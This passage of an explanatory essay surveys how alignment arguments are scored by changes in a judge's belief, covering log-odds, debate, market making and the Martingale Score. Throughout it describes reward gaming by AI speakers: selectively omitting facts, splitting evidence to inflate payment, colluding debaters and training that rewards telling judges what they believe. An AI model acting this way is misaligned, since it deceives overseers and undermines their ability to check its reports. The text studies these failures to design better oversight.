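# Judging Alignment Arguments by Whether They Change a Judge's Mind

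## What it means to judge an argument by whether it changes someone's mind

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems act as the people responsible for them intend. Much of the field depends on arguments. Researchers argue about how dangerous future systems will be, and AI systems argue to their supervisors that an answer or a piece of research is correct. A common way to evaluate such an argument is to show it to a chosen judge, who may be a person, a panel or another AI model, and count it as a success if the judge then believes its conclusion more than before.

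Suppose a judge thinks there is a 40% chance that a certain monitoring method would catch an AI system trying to deceive its developers. After reading an argument that it would, she raises her estimate to 65%. Each estimate is a credence, meaning how probable she thinks the claim is. Her credence before reading the argument (40%) is her prior, and her credence afterward (65%) is her posterior. If the evaluator also requires her to choose between "it works" and "it doesn't", her final choice is her verdict, which has presumably changed from "it doesn't" to "it works".

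Suppose a judge reads a two-page argument that a monitoring method works, and her confidence that it does rises from 40% to 65%. A scorer would record a gain of 25 percentage points and rank this argument above one that moved her by 10. The scorer would record the same gain whether or not the method works, so the score doesn't measure whether the argument moved her closer to the truth. She may have followed the reasoning, or she may have been impressed by the confident tone and the long list of citations. She might also have moved some of the way after thinking for five minutes with no argument at all, and a colleague who also began at 40% might have read the same two pages and stayed there.

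### Why evaluators use the test anyway

Many questions about alignment have no ground truth, meaning a correct answer known in advance, like those an examiner uses to mark a mathematics exam. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "conceptual" for questions that have no realistically accessible ground truth and no widely accepted method of settling them, but on which people can still make progress by weighing arguments. One of its examples is whether utilitarianism is the best moral theory, and the dataset's topics include AI safety.

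In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a paper from the UK government's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) explain why alignment has so many questions of this sort. Researchers want to know whether a system will do something harmful once it is in use, but they can't safely deploy a dangerous system to find out. So they study proxies, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and then have to argue from those results to how the real system will behave. Physicists can tolerate some bad arguments because later experiments expose them, but a bad argument that a powerful system is safe may come to light only after the system's release.

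Often the judge also knows less than the speaker. Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, sort tasks by how much a human supervisor can do. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as labelling a picture. A person can't do others but can recognise when they are done well, such as making an oddly built robot do a backflip. A third kind of task has answers whose flaws are too subtle for the supervisor to notice unless someone else points them out. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes a similar difficulty. A person can read a weaker system's transcript and see whether it misbehaved, but can't check a system smarter than they are in this way. Research on scalable oversight looks for ways to supervise systems more capable than the supervisor.

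Developers also need a numerical score to train a system. In human feedback training, people rate or compare a system's outputs, and the developer adjusts the system to produce more of what the raters preferred. Because human time is expensive, developers commonly train a second model to predict the ratings, or have an AI model judge the outputs and use its verdict as the score. In each case, a judge's approval shapes the system.

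*ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* describes a simple way that approval can differ from truth. If trainers reward a model only on questions they can answer correctly, a model that gives true answers and one that gives whatever answers the trainers already believe will earn the same reward, so training doesn't favour the truthful one. If the training also includes questions on which the trainers are mistaken, the model that repeats their beliefs earns more. Bowkis and colleagues conclude that direct training on human feedback is not enough for the hardest research tasks.

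### Persuasive, well reasoned and true

An argument is persuasive if the judge's belief moves towards its conclusion. It is well reasoned if its premises give good grounds for that conclusion. Whether the conclusion is true does not depend on the arguments made for it. Belief change measures persuasiveness, but the evaluator usually wants to know whether the argument is well reasoned or whether its conclusion is true.

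Philosophers have long complained about this substitution. Siegel (2023), in *Arguing with Arguments*, cites the everyday remark "That's a good argument. It sure persuaded me!" and points out that it reports the speaker's reaction. Siegel considers an argument epistemically good to the extent that its premises make it rational to believe the conclusion. Siegel allows that people may reasonably ask whether an argument persuaded anyone or produced agreement, but gives priority to the question of rational belief.

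The dataset of Cooper and colleagues includes a mock proof that one can derive a moral "ought" from plain facts. Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline; all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true; therefore Bertie morally ought to marry Madeline. One critique objects that the first premise already contains an "ought". Opus 4, an AI model made by Anthropic, gave this objection 0.9 out of 1 for strength and full marks for correctness. Three human raters gave it 0, 0 and 0.1 for strength. Their low marks make sense, because the premise only reports what somebody believes, which is a plain fact whatever the belief is about. Another critique objects to the second premise, because saying that all of Aunt Dahlia's beliefs are true, including her moral ones, already says that people ought to do what she thinks they ought to do. The raters gave that critique nearly full marks.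 Both critiques conclude that the proof fails. If the raters are right, the first critique persuaded Opus 4 and reached a true conclusion, but gave a bad reason for it.

An argument can also have one of these properties and lack another in other ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Argument and Argumentation* (2021) notes that even a strong inductive argument, one that generalises from past cases, can have true premises and a false conclusion. It also describes seductive arguments that leave people with less accurate beliefs than before, and sound arguments that fail to persuade because the listener's political or religious identity is at stake.

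A judge's change of mind can still be evidence that an argument is good, if she responds to good reasons more than to bad ones. Plato's *Gorgias* compares rhetoric to pastry-baking, which is pleasant but unhealthy, and philosophy to medicine, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also gives a different reading of the Greek philosophers, in which they had to be persuasive as well as aim at truth.

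How much an onlooker learns from a judge's change of mind depends on how often arguments move the judge when the conclusion is true and how often they do when it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that arguments move a certain judge by 25 points or more in 60% of cases where the conclusion is true and in 30% of cases where it is false. An onlooker who thinks true and false equally likely, and then hears that the judge moved that far, should raise the probability of "true" to 60/(60 + 30), or two thirds. If both rates are 60%, the probability should stay at one half. If false conclusions move the judge that far more often than true ones, the onlooker should lower the probability.

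Nobody can measure these rates directly on a question with no answer key. Experimenters therefore often test a judge on questions where they have the ground truth, compute judge accuracy (the share of verdicts that match it), and hope that the judge is about as reliable on the questions they care about. That is hard to check, and a judge that does well on history or physics can still fall for a certain kind of bad argument about AI.

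### Particular and universal audiences

Another difficulty is that an argument's success may depend on the judge as well as the argument, as with the colleague who read the same two pages and stayed at 40%. In *Traité de l'argumentation* (1958), published in English as *The New Rhetoric* (1969), Chaïm Perelman and Lucie Olbrechts-Tyteca base their theory of argumentation on the idea that arguing aims to win an audience's agreement and so is always relative to that audience.

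They did not want to say that any argument is good as long as its audience accepts it, so they distinguished persuading from convincing. ICAR's *Persuade, Convince*, an encyclopedia entry from a French research laboratory, quotes the distinction in full. "Persuasive" argumentation "only claims validity for a particular audience", while "convincing" argumentation "presumes to gain the adherence of every rational being". A particular audience is an actual group or person, such as a jury or a grant committee. The universal audience is an ideal, made up of all normal adults or all reasonable people, and the speaker has to imagine what it would accept. ICAR observes that they are stipulating how they will use the two words, since in ordinary English "persuade" and "convince" mean much the same.

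*A Thousand Faces* (Zhuang, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) uses a camping example to show how the same argument can affect seemingly similar people differently. Two people both think camping is exhausting and both want a restful weekend, so a questionnaire about their beliefs and wishes would make them look identical. But one remembers a leaking tent, while the other remembers doing all the shopping, driving and cooking. "The tent is better this time" gives the first camper a reason to reconsider but doesn't address the second camper's objection.

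The judges in any actual evaluation are a particular audience, whether they are five hundred people recruited online or an AI model with a fixed set of instructions. An evaluator who calls an argument convincing, in Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca's sense, is generalizing from those judges to reasonable people in general, and that inference needs separate support. A larger panel helps only if its members don't share blind spots.

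The universal audience is also a difficult standard to check against. *Perelman's Universal Audience* (2002), a conference paper, argues that the notion shifts between two incompatible readings. It can refer to what everyone does accept, though no speaker can address everyone, or to what people ought to accept, in which case the audience shrinks to a well-read few. An evaluator who appoints "reasonable experts" to stand in for humanity has the same problem, because somebody has to decide who counts as reasonable, and whoever loses the argument may well dispute the choice.

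Perelman and Olbrechts-Tyteca also held that a speaker must adapt to the audience to be effective. But according to notes on their book from McMaster University, a speaker who could win only by ignoble means may choose not to try. Training a model on a judge's verdicts automatically adapts it to the judge, but doesn't give it a similar option to decline unless the developer adds one.

### The families of design

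Evaluators have built the test in several forms, which differ in who speaks, who judges and what they count as success.

| Design | Who speaks | Who judges | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Two speakers, for opposing answers | A person, panel or AI model that follows the exchange | The judge's verdict goes to the speaker's answer |
| Persuasion benchmark | An AI model, sometimes with human speakers for comparison | A listener, human or simulated | The listener agrees more than before, or accepts the claim outright |
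| Prize | Anyone who enters an essay | The sponsor, or a panel it appoints | The judges change their credences, or choose the essay as the best |
| Adversarial collaboration | People who disagree, working together | Usually the participants themselves | Someone's credence changes, or both sides agree on what would change it |

Irving and colleagues introduced debate to AI safety in 2018. A debater succeeds by winning the verdict, while the protocol succeeds if the verdicts tend to be right, which experimenters can test only where they know the correct answers. Experimenters usually compare debate with consultancy, in which a single speaker argues for an assigned answer, right or wrong, and the judge can ask questions but hears no opponent.

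In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) used both protocols. They chose ten scientific and technological subjects that few members of the public know well, and wrote pairs of statements about them, one true and one false. Before and after reading the debate, each judge picked the statement that seemed correct and gave a confidence from 0 to 100. Without the first answer, a judge who already knew which statement was true would be counted as a success for the debate.

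Persuasion benchmarks often don't need ground truth. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), British participants rated their agreement with a policy stance from 0 to 100, held a text conversation with a human or an AI persuader, and rated it again. Other participants chatted with an AI model about a neutral, non-political topic. The researchers compared the two groups to avoid counting changes that would have happened anyway as persuasion. No answer key could mark a policy stance right or wrong, and the design measures only persuasive power.

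Zhuang and colleagues replaced the human listener with an AI model playing one of 1,000 invented people, each with a history that explains their views. A separate call to an AI model decides whether the persuader succeeded, which requires the listener to explicitly agree now, with no unmet condition. If a listener says "I'd agree if you showed me the costs", the attempt therefore counts as a failure, even if that listener's credence has risen a lot.

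The sponsor of an essay prize can publish its current credences and offer money for essays that shift them, as the Future Fund, a philanthropic fund, did in 2022 for arguments about AI risk. Entrants then know, unusually, which audience they have to persuade and roughly what it believes. There may be no opposing speaker, in which case any rebuttal has to come from the judges or other entrants.

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree test their claims together. They might design a study whose outcome both sides agree in advance to take seriously, or look for a crux, a question whose answer would change what one side believes about the larger dispute. They can succeed without either side conceding if they replace a vague disagreement with a question that someone can answer. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) applies this idea to AI systems.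 AI consultants who disagree try to reduce their dispute to simpler cruxes, which a much weaker judge can verify without weighing the whole dispute.

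## How a change of belief is measured and scored

Each of these designs needs a rule for turning a judge's answers into a score, and the choice of rule can change which of two arguments scores higher. In the formulas below, p is the judge's prior and q is the posterior, both as fractions between 0 and 1.

### Verdicts, points and log-odds

The simplest rule looks only at the verdict. The speaker scores 1 if the judge chooses the speaker's answer and 0 if not, and the win rate is the number of wins divided by the number of rounds. An evaluator who also asks for a verdict beforehand can count reversals. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, did this with AI models as the judges. They asked yes-or-no questions, argued for the wrong answer over several turns, and calculated

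misinformed rate at turn n = (questions the model got right at the start and wrong by turn n) ÷ (all questions)

Verdicts are easy to collect but don't show most of the change in a judge's confidence. The verdict reverses when confidence drops from 51% to 49%, but not when it drops from 99% to 51%.

The change in percentage points, 100 × (q − p), keeps that information. If speakers argue for different sides, the score also needs a sign. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) uses (q − p) × s, where s is +1 if the speaker supports the claim and −1 if they oppose it. The study's AI persuader supported the claim if the participant began at 50 or below on a 100-point agreement scale, and otherwise opposed it. People who give an extreme answer once tend to give a milder one the next time, and in this design any drift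 back towards the middle counts as persuasion. A control group like the one Hackenburg and colleagues used corrects for that. Moore and colleagues included one, whose members rated a claim but discussed an unrelated topic.

A third rule uses odds. The odds of a claim are p/(1 − p), so 50% is odds of 1 and 95% is odds of 19. Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating on evidence, has a simple form in odds: the posterior odds equal the prior odds times the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Taking logarithms gives

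change in log-odds = ln[q/(1 − q)] − ln[p/(1 − p)] = ln(likelihood ratio)

A judge who goes from 50% to 60% moves 10 percentage points, and her odds rise from 1 to 1.5, a change of about 0.41 in log-odds. A judge who goes from 95% to 99% moves only 4 points, but her odds rise from 19 to 99, a change of about 1.65 in log-odds, which is about four times as large. Evidence strong enough to move a judge from 50% to 60% would move a judge at 95% only to about 96.6%.

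Log-odds suit an evaluator who wants to know how strong the judge found the evidence, while percentage points suit one whose decisions depend on expected losses. For a funder facing a harm of fixed size, a rise in its probability from 50% to 60% adds more expected harm than a rise from 95% to 99%.

Changes in log-odds can be misleading near 0% and 100%. A change from 1% to 2%, which may only reflect careless rounding, comes to 0.70, more than the change from 50% to 60%. An answer of exactly 0% or 100% makes the score infinite. An evaluator also cannot simply add up the log-odds changes from several arguments, because the arguments may overlap. For this reason, one commenter on Grace and Young's *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* (2024) opposed asking readers for each argument's likelihood ratio.

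A fourth rule gives full marks if the judge's belief crosses a threshold T (p < T ≤ q) and no marks otherwise. Some essay prizes on AI risk have used this kind of rule. Researchers also use thresholds to describe an audience. Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed 89 people before and after a talk by Soares at Harvard. The share who put the risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment from AI at 40% or more rose from 57% to 65%.

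Four imaginary judges show how much the rule matters.

| Prior → posterior | Change in points | Change in log-odds | Rises above 50%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% → 45% | 25 | 1.19 | No |
| 50% → 60% | 10 | 0.41 | Yes |
| 95% → 99% | 4 | 1.65 | No |
| 48% → 52% | 4 | 0.16 | Yes |

An argument that moves a judge from 20% to 45% scores higher than one that moves a judge from 95% to 99% if the score is the change in percentage points, but lower if it is the change in log-odds. Neither argument scores anything under a rule that counts only moves from below 50% to above it.

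Under the last rule, listeners declare that their own view has changed. On r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's view, the poster answers it with a delta (Δ). In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) used 3,016 pairs of replies from this forum. Both replies in a pair answered the same post, but only one earned a delta. They left out deltas that came only after further back-and-forth, so that each remaining delta reflected a single argument.

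A delta comes from someone who held the view and had a reason to defend it, which makes it more realistic than a rating from a paid participant. But it doesn't show how much the poster's view changed, and a missing delta could mean that the poster rejected the reply or never read it. University of Zurich researchers also used deltas to measure success in an experiment they ran on the forum without telling its members.

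AI models are poor at predicting deltas. Chen and colleagues asked eight models to play the original poster and decide whether each reply had changed their view. Agreement with the real posters ranged from 0.079 for GPT-4o-mini to 0.178 for GPT-5.5, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The models were wrong in 41% to 46% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. When the researchers instead asked the models to predict the poster's reaction as an outside observer, every model answered more often that the view had not changed.

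### Market making

If a speaker is rewarded according to a score, the speaker has an incentive to exploit the score's faults. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example. A judge thinks an event has a 10% chance of happening, and the speaker knows two facts about it. The first fact alone would raise the judge's credence to 40%, but both together would raise it only to 20%. A speaker who is rewarded more the further the judge moves will mention only the first fact, leaving the judge at 40% without having said anything false.

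Evan Hubinger's *AI safety via market making* (2020) proposes a different reward. The speaker earns money, so to speak, by shifting a prediction of what the judge will believe at the end, after hearing everything. The scheme has a human judge and two AI models, a predictor and an adversary. For a yes-or-no question it works like this:

1. The predictor estimates the probability that the judge will finally give to "yes".
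2. The adversary writes an argument meant to move that estimate as far as possible, in either direction.
3. The predictor reads the argument and makes a new estimate.
4. The two models repeat this until the estimates stop changing or they reach a fixed number of rounds.
5. The judge reads all the arguments and gives a final credence.
6. Training rewards the predictor for each estimate that was close to the judge's final credence, and rewards the adversary at each step for the size of the shift, in its simplest form |new estimate − old estimate|.

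The developer then throws the adversary away and uses the predictor to answer questions.

Hubinger got the idea from prediction markets, where people buy shares that pay $1 if an event happens. Suppose a "yes" share costs c dollars, a "no" share costs 1 − c, and a trader can change the event's true probability to r. If r is above c, the trader buys "yes" shares and expects a profit of (r − c)/c per dollar spent. If r is below c, the trader buys "no" shares and expects (c − r)/(1 − c). Either way, the expected profit grows with the distance between r and c. In Hubinger's scheme, the predictor's estimate corresponds to the price, and arguments change the judge's belief as the trader changes the event's probability. A stable estimate suggests that no available argument, including those nobody has made yet, would change the judge's belief much.

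This should help with the two facts. A good predictor would expect the second fact to come out later and so would not jump to 40%. If it did jump, the adversary could earn 20 points in the next round by revealing the second fact.

The scheme works only if the adversary is myopic, meaning that it tries to maximise only its reward for the current step. Katja Grace's "How to buy a truth from a liar" had earlier suggested paying an informant whenever their information changes the buyer's mind. Paul Christiano concluded that this would fail because the informant would split the information into many small pieces to collect more money. For example, if an informant has one strong reason for a claim and one against it, the two together might move the buyer's confidence from 50% to 60%. The informant would be paid for 10 points of movement for revealing both at once, but revealing the favourable reason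 first might move the buyer to 80% and then back to 60%, which earns payment for 50 points. Hubinger considers the need for myopia an advantage, because checking whether a model plans ahead at all may be easier than checking how far ahead it plans.

The most basic objection is that a judge can settle on a wrong answer. Hubinger accepts that some false arguments may convince people more than any true one, and suggests cross-examination as a partial remedy. Each new version of the adversary could question a saved copy of the version that made an earlier argument, inspect its internal workings, and earn a reward for exposing a lie.

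A commenter on the post also argued that market making is harder for the judge than debate, because she has to reach the right conclusion from the arguments instead of only recognising which of two is better. Suppose the question is the sum of N numbers, and each argument may add only two of them. Debaters can keep narrowing their disagreement to one half of the list, so debate takes on the order of log N steps, while market making takes about N. Hubinger replied that the adversary could cite the predictor's own answers for shorter lists, but then the judge has to trust answers that she can't check.

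It is also unclear whether training would converge. Once the predictor gives the right answer from the start, the adversary gets no reward. An adversary that revealed evidence at random would keep the predictor uncertain and continue to be rewarded. Hubinger answers that an adversary that chooses its policy for its effect on the predictor is not myopic in the required sense. The developer must then train a myopic adversary and confirm that it is myopic.

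Experiments have only begun to address these doubts. In *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making*, a 2024 course project, Holmes had openly available language models play the roles but had not yet built the training steps, so the project can't show how the rewards would affect the models' behaviour. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes a version in which language models act as traders and update a shared probability as they present evidence. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh extend market making to decisions other than yes-or-no forecasts, but call their mechanism imperfect.

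### How far a coherent judge should move

All these scores reward movement, so it helps to know how much a rational judge would move. Call a judge coherent if her credences obey the laws of probability and she updates by Bayes' rule. Before she hears an argument for claim C, she doesn't know exactly what it will contain. Let e stand for each thing it might contain. Averaging her possible posteriors, weighted by how probable she thinks each e is, gives

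E[q] = Σ P(e) × P(C given e) = Σ P(C and e) = P(C) = p

The judge's expected posterior equals her prior. She can still think an argument will probably raise her credence, but only if she also sees a smaller chance of a larger fall. For example, if her credence is 40%, she might see an 80% chance that it will rise to 45% and a 20% chance that it will fall to 20%, which gives a weighted average of 40%.

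A similar rule covers the size of the movement. The quantity p(1 − p) measures her uncertainty. It is largest at 50%, where it equals 0.25, and zero at 0% and 100%. Because E[q] = p,

expected squared movement: E[(q − p)²] = E[q²] − 2p × E[q] + p² = E[q²] − p²

expected fall in uncertainty: p(1 − p) − E[q(1 − q)] = p − p² − E[q] + E[q²] = E[q²] − p²

The two are equal. For the judge at 40%, both are 0.01. The equality also holds over any number of steps if one adds up the squared movements. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) built a statistical test of rationality on it in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*.

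Augenblick and Rabin's 2019 working version uses two coin tosses as an example. An observer starts with a 25% credence that both will land heads. If the first lands heads, she moves to 50% and then to either 0% or 100%, for a total squared movement of 5/16. If the first lands tails, she drops to 0%, for a total of 1/16. The average is 3/16, which equals 0.25 × 0.75, her initial uncertainty.

The test can reveal over-reaction. A judge who takes every new argument too seriously might swing from 30% to 80%, back to 40% and up again, without getting much closer to certainty. The sum of her squared movements then exceeds her fall in uncertainty. People who neglect their priors show the same excess, so the test alone can't tell the two faults apart. Under-reaction and confirmation bias tend to produce too little movement.

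Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, the forecasters' beliefs moved 20% more than their fall in uncertainty justified, and those who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others. In a large sports betting market, movement and the fall in uncertainty were nearly equal after the researchers removed rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

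Careless reporting also adds movement, though probably not enough to explain the forecasters' excess movement. In one simulation, the researchers took a person whose real credence was 50% and scattered their reports so that nearly all fell within a 20-point range. This produced only about 8% too much movement. To reach 20%, the range would have to be nearly 50 points wide.

For a single step, squared movement minus the fall in uncertainty simplifies to (2p − 1)(p − q). This is positive when the judge moves towards 50% and negative when she moves away from it. It is zero whenever she starts at 50%, so the test can't detect errors in the first step of an experiment whose judges start there. A judge with mistaken beliefs about the world can also pass the test, as long as she updates consistently with those beliefs.

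An audience that shifts mostly in one direction after a talk hasn't necessarily made a mistake. At the Harvard event, 35 of the 89 people changed their estimate of AI risk, 29 of them upwards. If the talk gave them good new evidence of higher risk, most of those who moved should have moved up. The rule E[q] = p applies to the average over everything the speaker might have said, and the audience heard only one version. But an attendee who knew beforehand that the talk would raise her estimate, whatever it contained, should have raised it before the talk.

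The equality also helps explain the problem with "How to buy a truth from a liar". For a coherent buyer, the expected total of squared movements can't exceed p(1 − p), however finely the informant divides the information. The total of absolute movements has no such limit, because many small movements back and forth can add up to any amount. An informant paid by absolute movement can therefore earn more by splitting up the information, even when the buyer is perfectly rational. Paying by squared movement removes that gain on average, provided the buyer allows for how the informant chooses what to reveal.

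### The Martingale Score

A sequence of credences whose expected next value always equals the current one is a martingale. He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, use this property to test language models as they reason through a question. For many questions they record the model's credence before and after a step of reasoning, and fit a straight line:

q − p = β₀ + β₁ × p + error

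The slope β₁ is the Martingale Score. For a coherent reasoner it should be about zero, because the prior should not predict the direction of the update. A positive score means that the model tends to become more confident in whatever it already favoured, which the researchers call belief entrenchment. If a model with a score of 0.10 starts one question at 80% and another at 30%, its change on the first will on average be 5 percentage points higher than its change on the second, counting downward changes as negative.

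He et al. tested six models from 2024 and 2025 with three different sets of instructions, on questions from forecasting sites, r/ChangeMyView and academic peer review. When the models reasoned step by step on their own, 51 of the 54 combinations of model, instructions and question source gave a positive score. The average was 0.037 for forecasting, 0.086 for peer review and 0.103 for r/ChangeMyView. Instructions to think critically barely helped overall, with an average score of 0.072 against 0.075 for no special instructions. The models tended to drift away from the middle, which looks like the opposite of the human forecasters' error of tending to drift back towards it.

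The score can be calculated without knowing the correct answers, but the researchers could check it on forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. Combinations with scores further from zero made less accurate forecasts. At a score of about 0.04, the forecasts were worse than answering 50% every time. The researchers did not find this link between score and accuracy for peer review, and suggest that acceptance decisions may be too noisy to serve as correct answers.

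The score ignores any shift that is the same for every prior. If a persuader raised a model's credence by 10 points on every question, regardless of the correct answer, the slope would be zero and the model would look coherent. The shift would appear in the intercept β₀, so evaluators of persuasion should report both the slope and the intercept.

### Getting a number from a person

Every formula so far assumes that the evaluator knows p and q, but how the question is asked can change both. AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* (2024), by Katja Grace and Nathan Young, reports four informal polls of about 570 Americans in total. Participants estimated how likely very advanced AI was to cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the likelihood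 again.

Some participants typed a number, some moved a slider and some clicked a button for a range such as 5–25%. Those with the slider changed their answers more often in both directions, probably because it is hard to return a slider to exactly the same place. Those with buttons gave much lower estimates before they had read anything. Young attributes this to the buttons for "below 1%" and "1–5%", which made low answers seem more acceptable. Button users also changed their answers about as often as people who typed, which is odd because a small change of mind shouldn't move an answer from one wide range to another.

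In the main poll of 500 people, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it and 65% kept it the same, for an average rise of about 1.3 points. One of the eleven arguments was a control, which claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. Participants rated it third most compelling, although it was third worst at raising estimates. One participant gave an argument 4 out of 5 and then cut their estimate from 26% to 0%. The average effect was so small that much of the movement could be noise, and the ratings were little help in telling real changes of belief from noise.

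Small changes to the page mattered more. The first poll listed counterarguments beneath each argument, and 21 people lowered their estimates while 7 raised them. When Grace and Young removed the counterarguments, estimates rose on average. The argument from expert opinion did worst. A commenter pointed out that it gave 5% as an example of an expert estimate, while half the participants had started at 11% or more. The example may therefore have drawn their answers down towards 5%.

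Kestin and Soares had people choose from seven probability ranges instead of giving exact numbers, and treated each answer as the middle of its range. A move up from the 40–60% range counts as 20 points, or 0.85 in log-odds, while a move from 80–95% to the top range counts as 10 points, or 1.72. Smaller changes may not show because the answer can stay in the same range. The study had no comparison group, and the researchers acknowledge that people who have just heard a talk about AI risk may feel pressure to report a higher number. The researchers also asked people how confident they were in their estimates, and the average rose from 2.72 to 3.02 out of 5. Belief-change scores don't record this kind of change, where a judge becomes more confident in an estimate without changing it.

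### Tracing belief turn by turn

Two judges can both go from 50% to 60% by very different routes. Moore and colleagues asked participants how much they agreed with the claim before the conversation, after every message from the AI persuader, and after the conversation. The participants they grouped by pattern of change fell into two clusters. The 44 people in one cluster barely moved, ending about 4 points closer to the persuader's side. The 40 people in the other moved a long way early on, then drifted part of the way back before settling about 44 points closer.

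Hardly anyone is near the average of the two clusters, about 23 points. The score also depends on when the conversation stops, because of the drift back. But Moore and colleagues point out that asking people the same question after every message may affect their answers, for example by making them want to seem consistent.

### Reading a model's belief

A language model produces its answer by assigning a probability to each possible next word or piece of a word, so researchers can also use these probabilities to measure an AI judge's change of belief. Huang and colleagues worried that a model might reject a persuader's argument in its written reply and still change its answer. After each persuasive message, they therefore asked the model the original question again in a separate prompt, told it to answer only "Yes" or "No", and looked at the probabilities for the first word. They kept these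 checks out of the conversation to avoid influencing the next turn.

Their method also shows when a model gives way. Llama 3.2-3B, a small model, switched to the wrong answer after 1.1 to 1.4 turns on average, while GPT-4o-mini lasted 4.8 turns on general knowledge questions. Huang and colleagues recorded only which answer the model favoured. An evaluator who wants a credence can use

credence in "yes" = P(Yes) ÷ [P(Yes) + P(No)]

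and put the result into any of the formulas above.

He et al. inferred a model's beliefs from its written reasoning. They argue that neither its word probabilities nor the confidence it reports reliably shows how strongly it believes something, and that users see only the text. GPT-4o read each step of the reasoning and assigned it a credence from 0 to 1. Its ratings correlated at 0.88 and 0.72 with those of two human readers, though on only about 20 questions each. GPT-4o and the human readers could still share an error. If models write more decisively as they approach a conclusion, even when their beliefs haven't changed, every reader may see growing confidence, which would raise the Martingale Score.

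Asking the model for its confidence can also distort the measurement. When Huang and colleagues had models state a confidence score during the conversation, the models gave up their correct answers sooner.

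## Debate: what an opposing speaker adds

A speaker with no opponent can mention facts that help their case and omit facts that hurt it, without saying anything false. An opponent has a reason to supply the missing facts. Irving and colleagues based their 2018 debate proposal on this difference and intended it for questions that a human judge couldn't answer alone.

### How the game works

In its simplest form, the game has five steps:

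1. Two AI debaters see a question, such as where the judge should go on holiday.
2. Each debater states an answer. They may give the same one.
3. They take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and decides who won. Her instructions might be to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.
5. One debater's gain is the other's loss, and training adjusts both to win more often.

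The debaters can be copies of one model, which improves by playing against itself, as Go programs do. After training, the developer can ask the model for an answer without running a debate.

In the holiday example, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. Each picks the reply that most weakens the other's case, rather than listing everything for and against the two places, so the exchange follows a single path through an enormous tree of possible arguments. If both choose well, that path is evidence about the whole tree. The judge can use it without examining the rest of the tree, just as a novice can read the final score of a Go game without being able to assess a professional's moves.

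Irving and colleagues compare debate to problem classes in complexity theory, treating the judge as a computer program that has to finish quickly. Alone, she can solve only problems that have a fast method. With one speaker to propose solutions, she can also solve problems whose solutions are easy to check (the class NP). With two perfect debaters, she can solve problems in PSPACE, those that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

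For example, Alice and Bob might debate how many prime numbers there are below a billion. Alice states the total and the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob says which. Alice splits that half again, and after about 30 rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check. The proof assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving and colleagues offer it only as an analogy.

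### When honesty is the winning strategy

The judge's verdict is informative only if, as Irving and colleagues write, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". If that holds, a liar loses to an opponent who exposes the lie, so the best strategy is to tell the truth convincingly. Otherwise, the same training produces better liars. Irving and colleagues treat the premise as an empirical question whose answer may vary with the subject and the judge.

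"AI Safety via Debate" tested debate on images of handwritten digits, with a judge program that saw only six pixels of each image. The program named the digit correctly 59.4% of the time when the pixels were chosen at random. When an honest debater and a liar took turns choosing the pixels, and the liar had to name a false digit at the start, the honest debater won 88.9% of the games. That fell to 74.4% when the liar could leave the digit open and adapt its claim to the pixels.

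Neither debater could fake a pixel, and debate in general needs some evidence that the judge can see and the debaters can't fake. A debate about whether a coin landed heads is useless if the judge never sees the coin. The debaters also have to be about equally strong, or the stronger one may tell lies that the weaker can't expose. And they have to be real opponents, because a developer who rewarded both for seeming honest might get two debaters who agree on the same lie.

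Debate also requires a capable judge. She must follow each step and be willing to give up a false belief even when the reply to it rests on premises she doesn't yet accept. Her opinion should settle before the debate ends, because otherwise the verdict depends on who spoke last. Another difficulty is that a debate follows one line of argument, but some questions depend on many weak pieces of evidence. Irving and colleagues suggest having debaters state their confidence in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if its speaker overstated it.

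Even if honesty is the best strategy, training may not find it or stick to it. Two debaters who are always honest get no practice at exposing lies and might forget how, and then a debater that starts lying will win for a while. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) therefore requires an "exploration guarantee", meaning evidence that no other strategy would have earned the trained model much more reward.

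### What the judge should vote on

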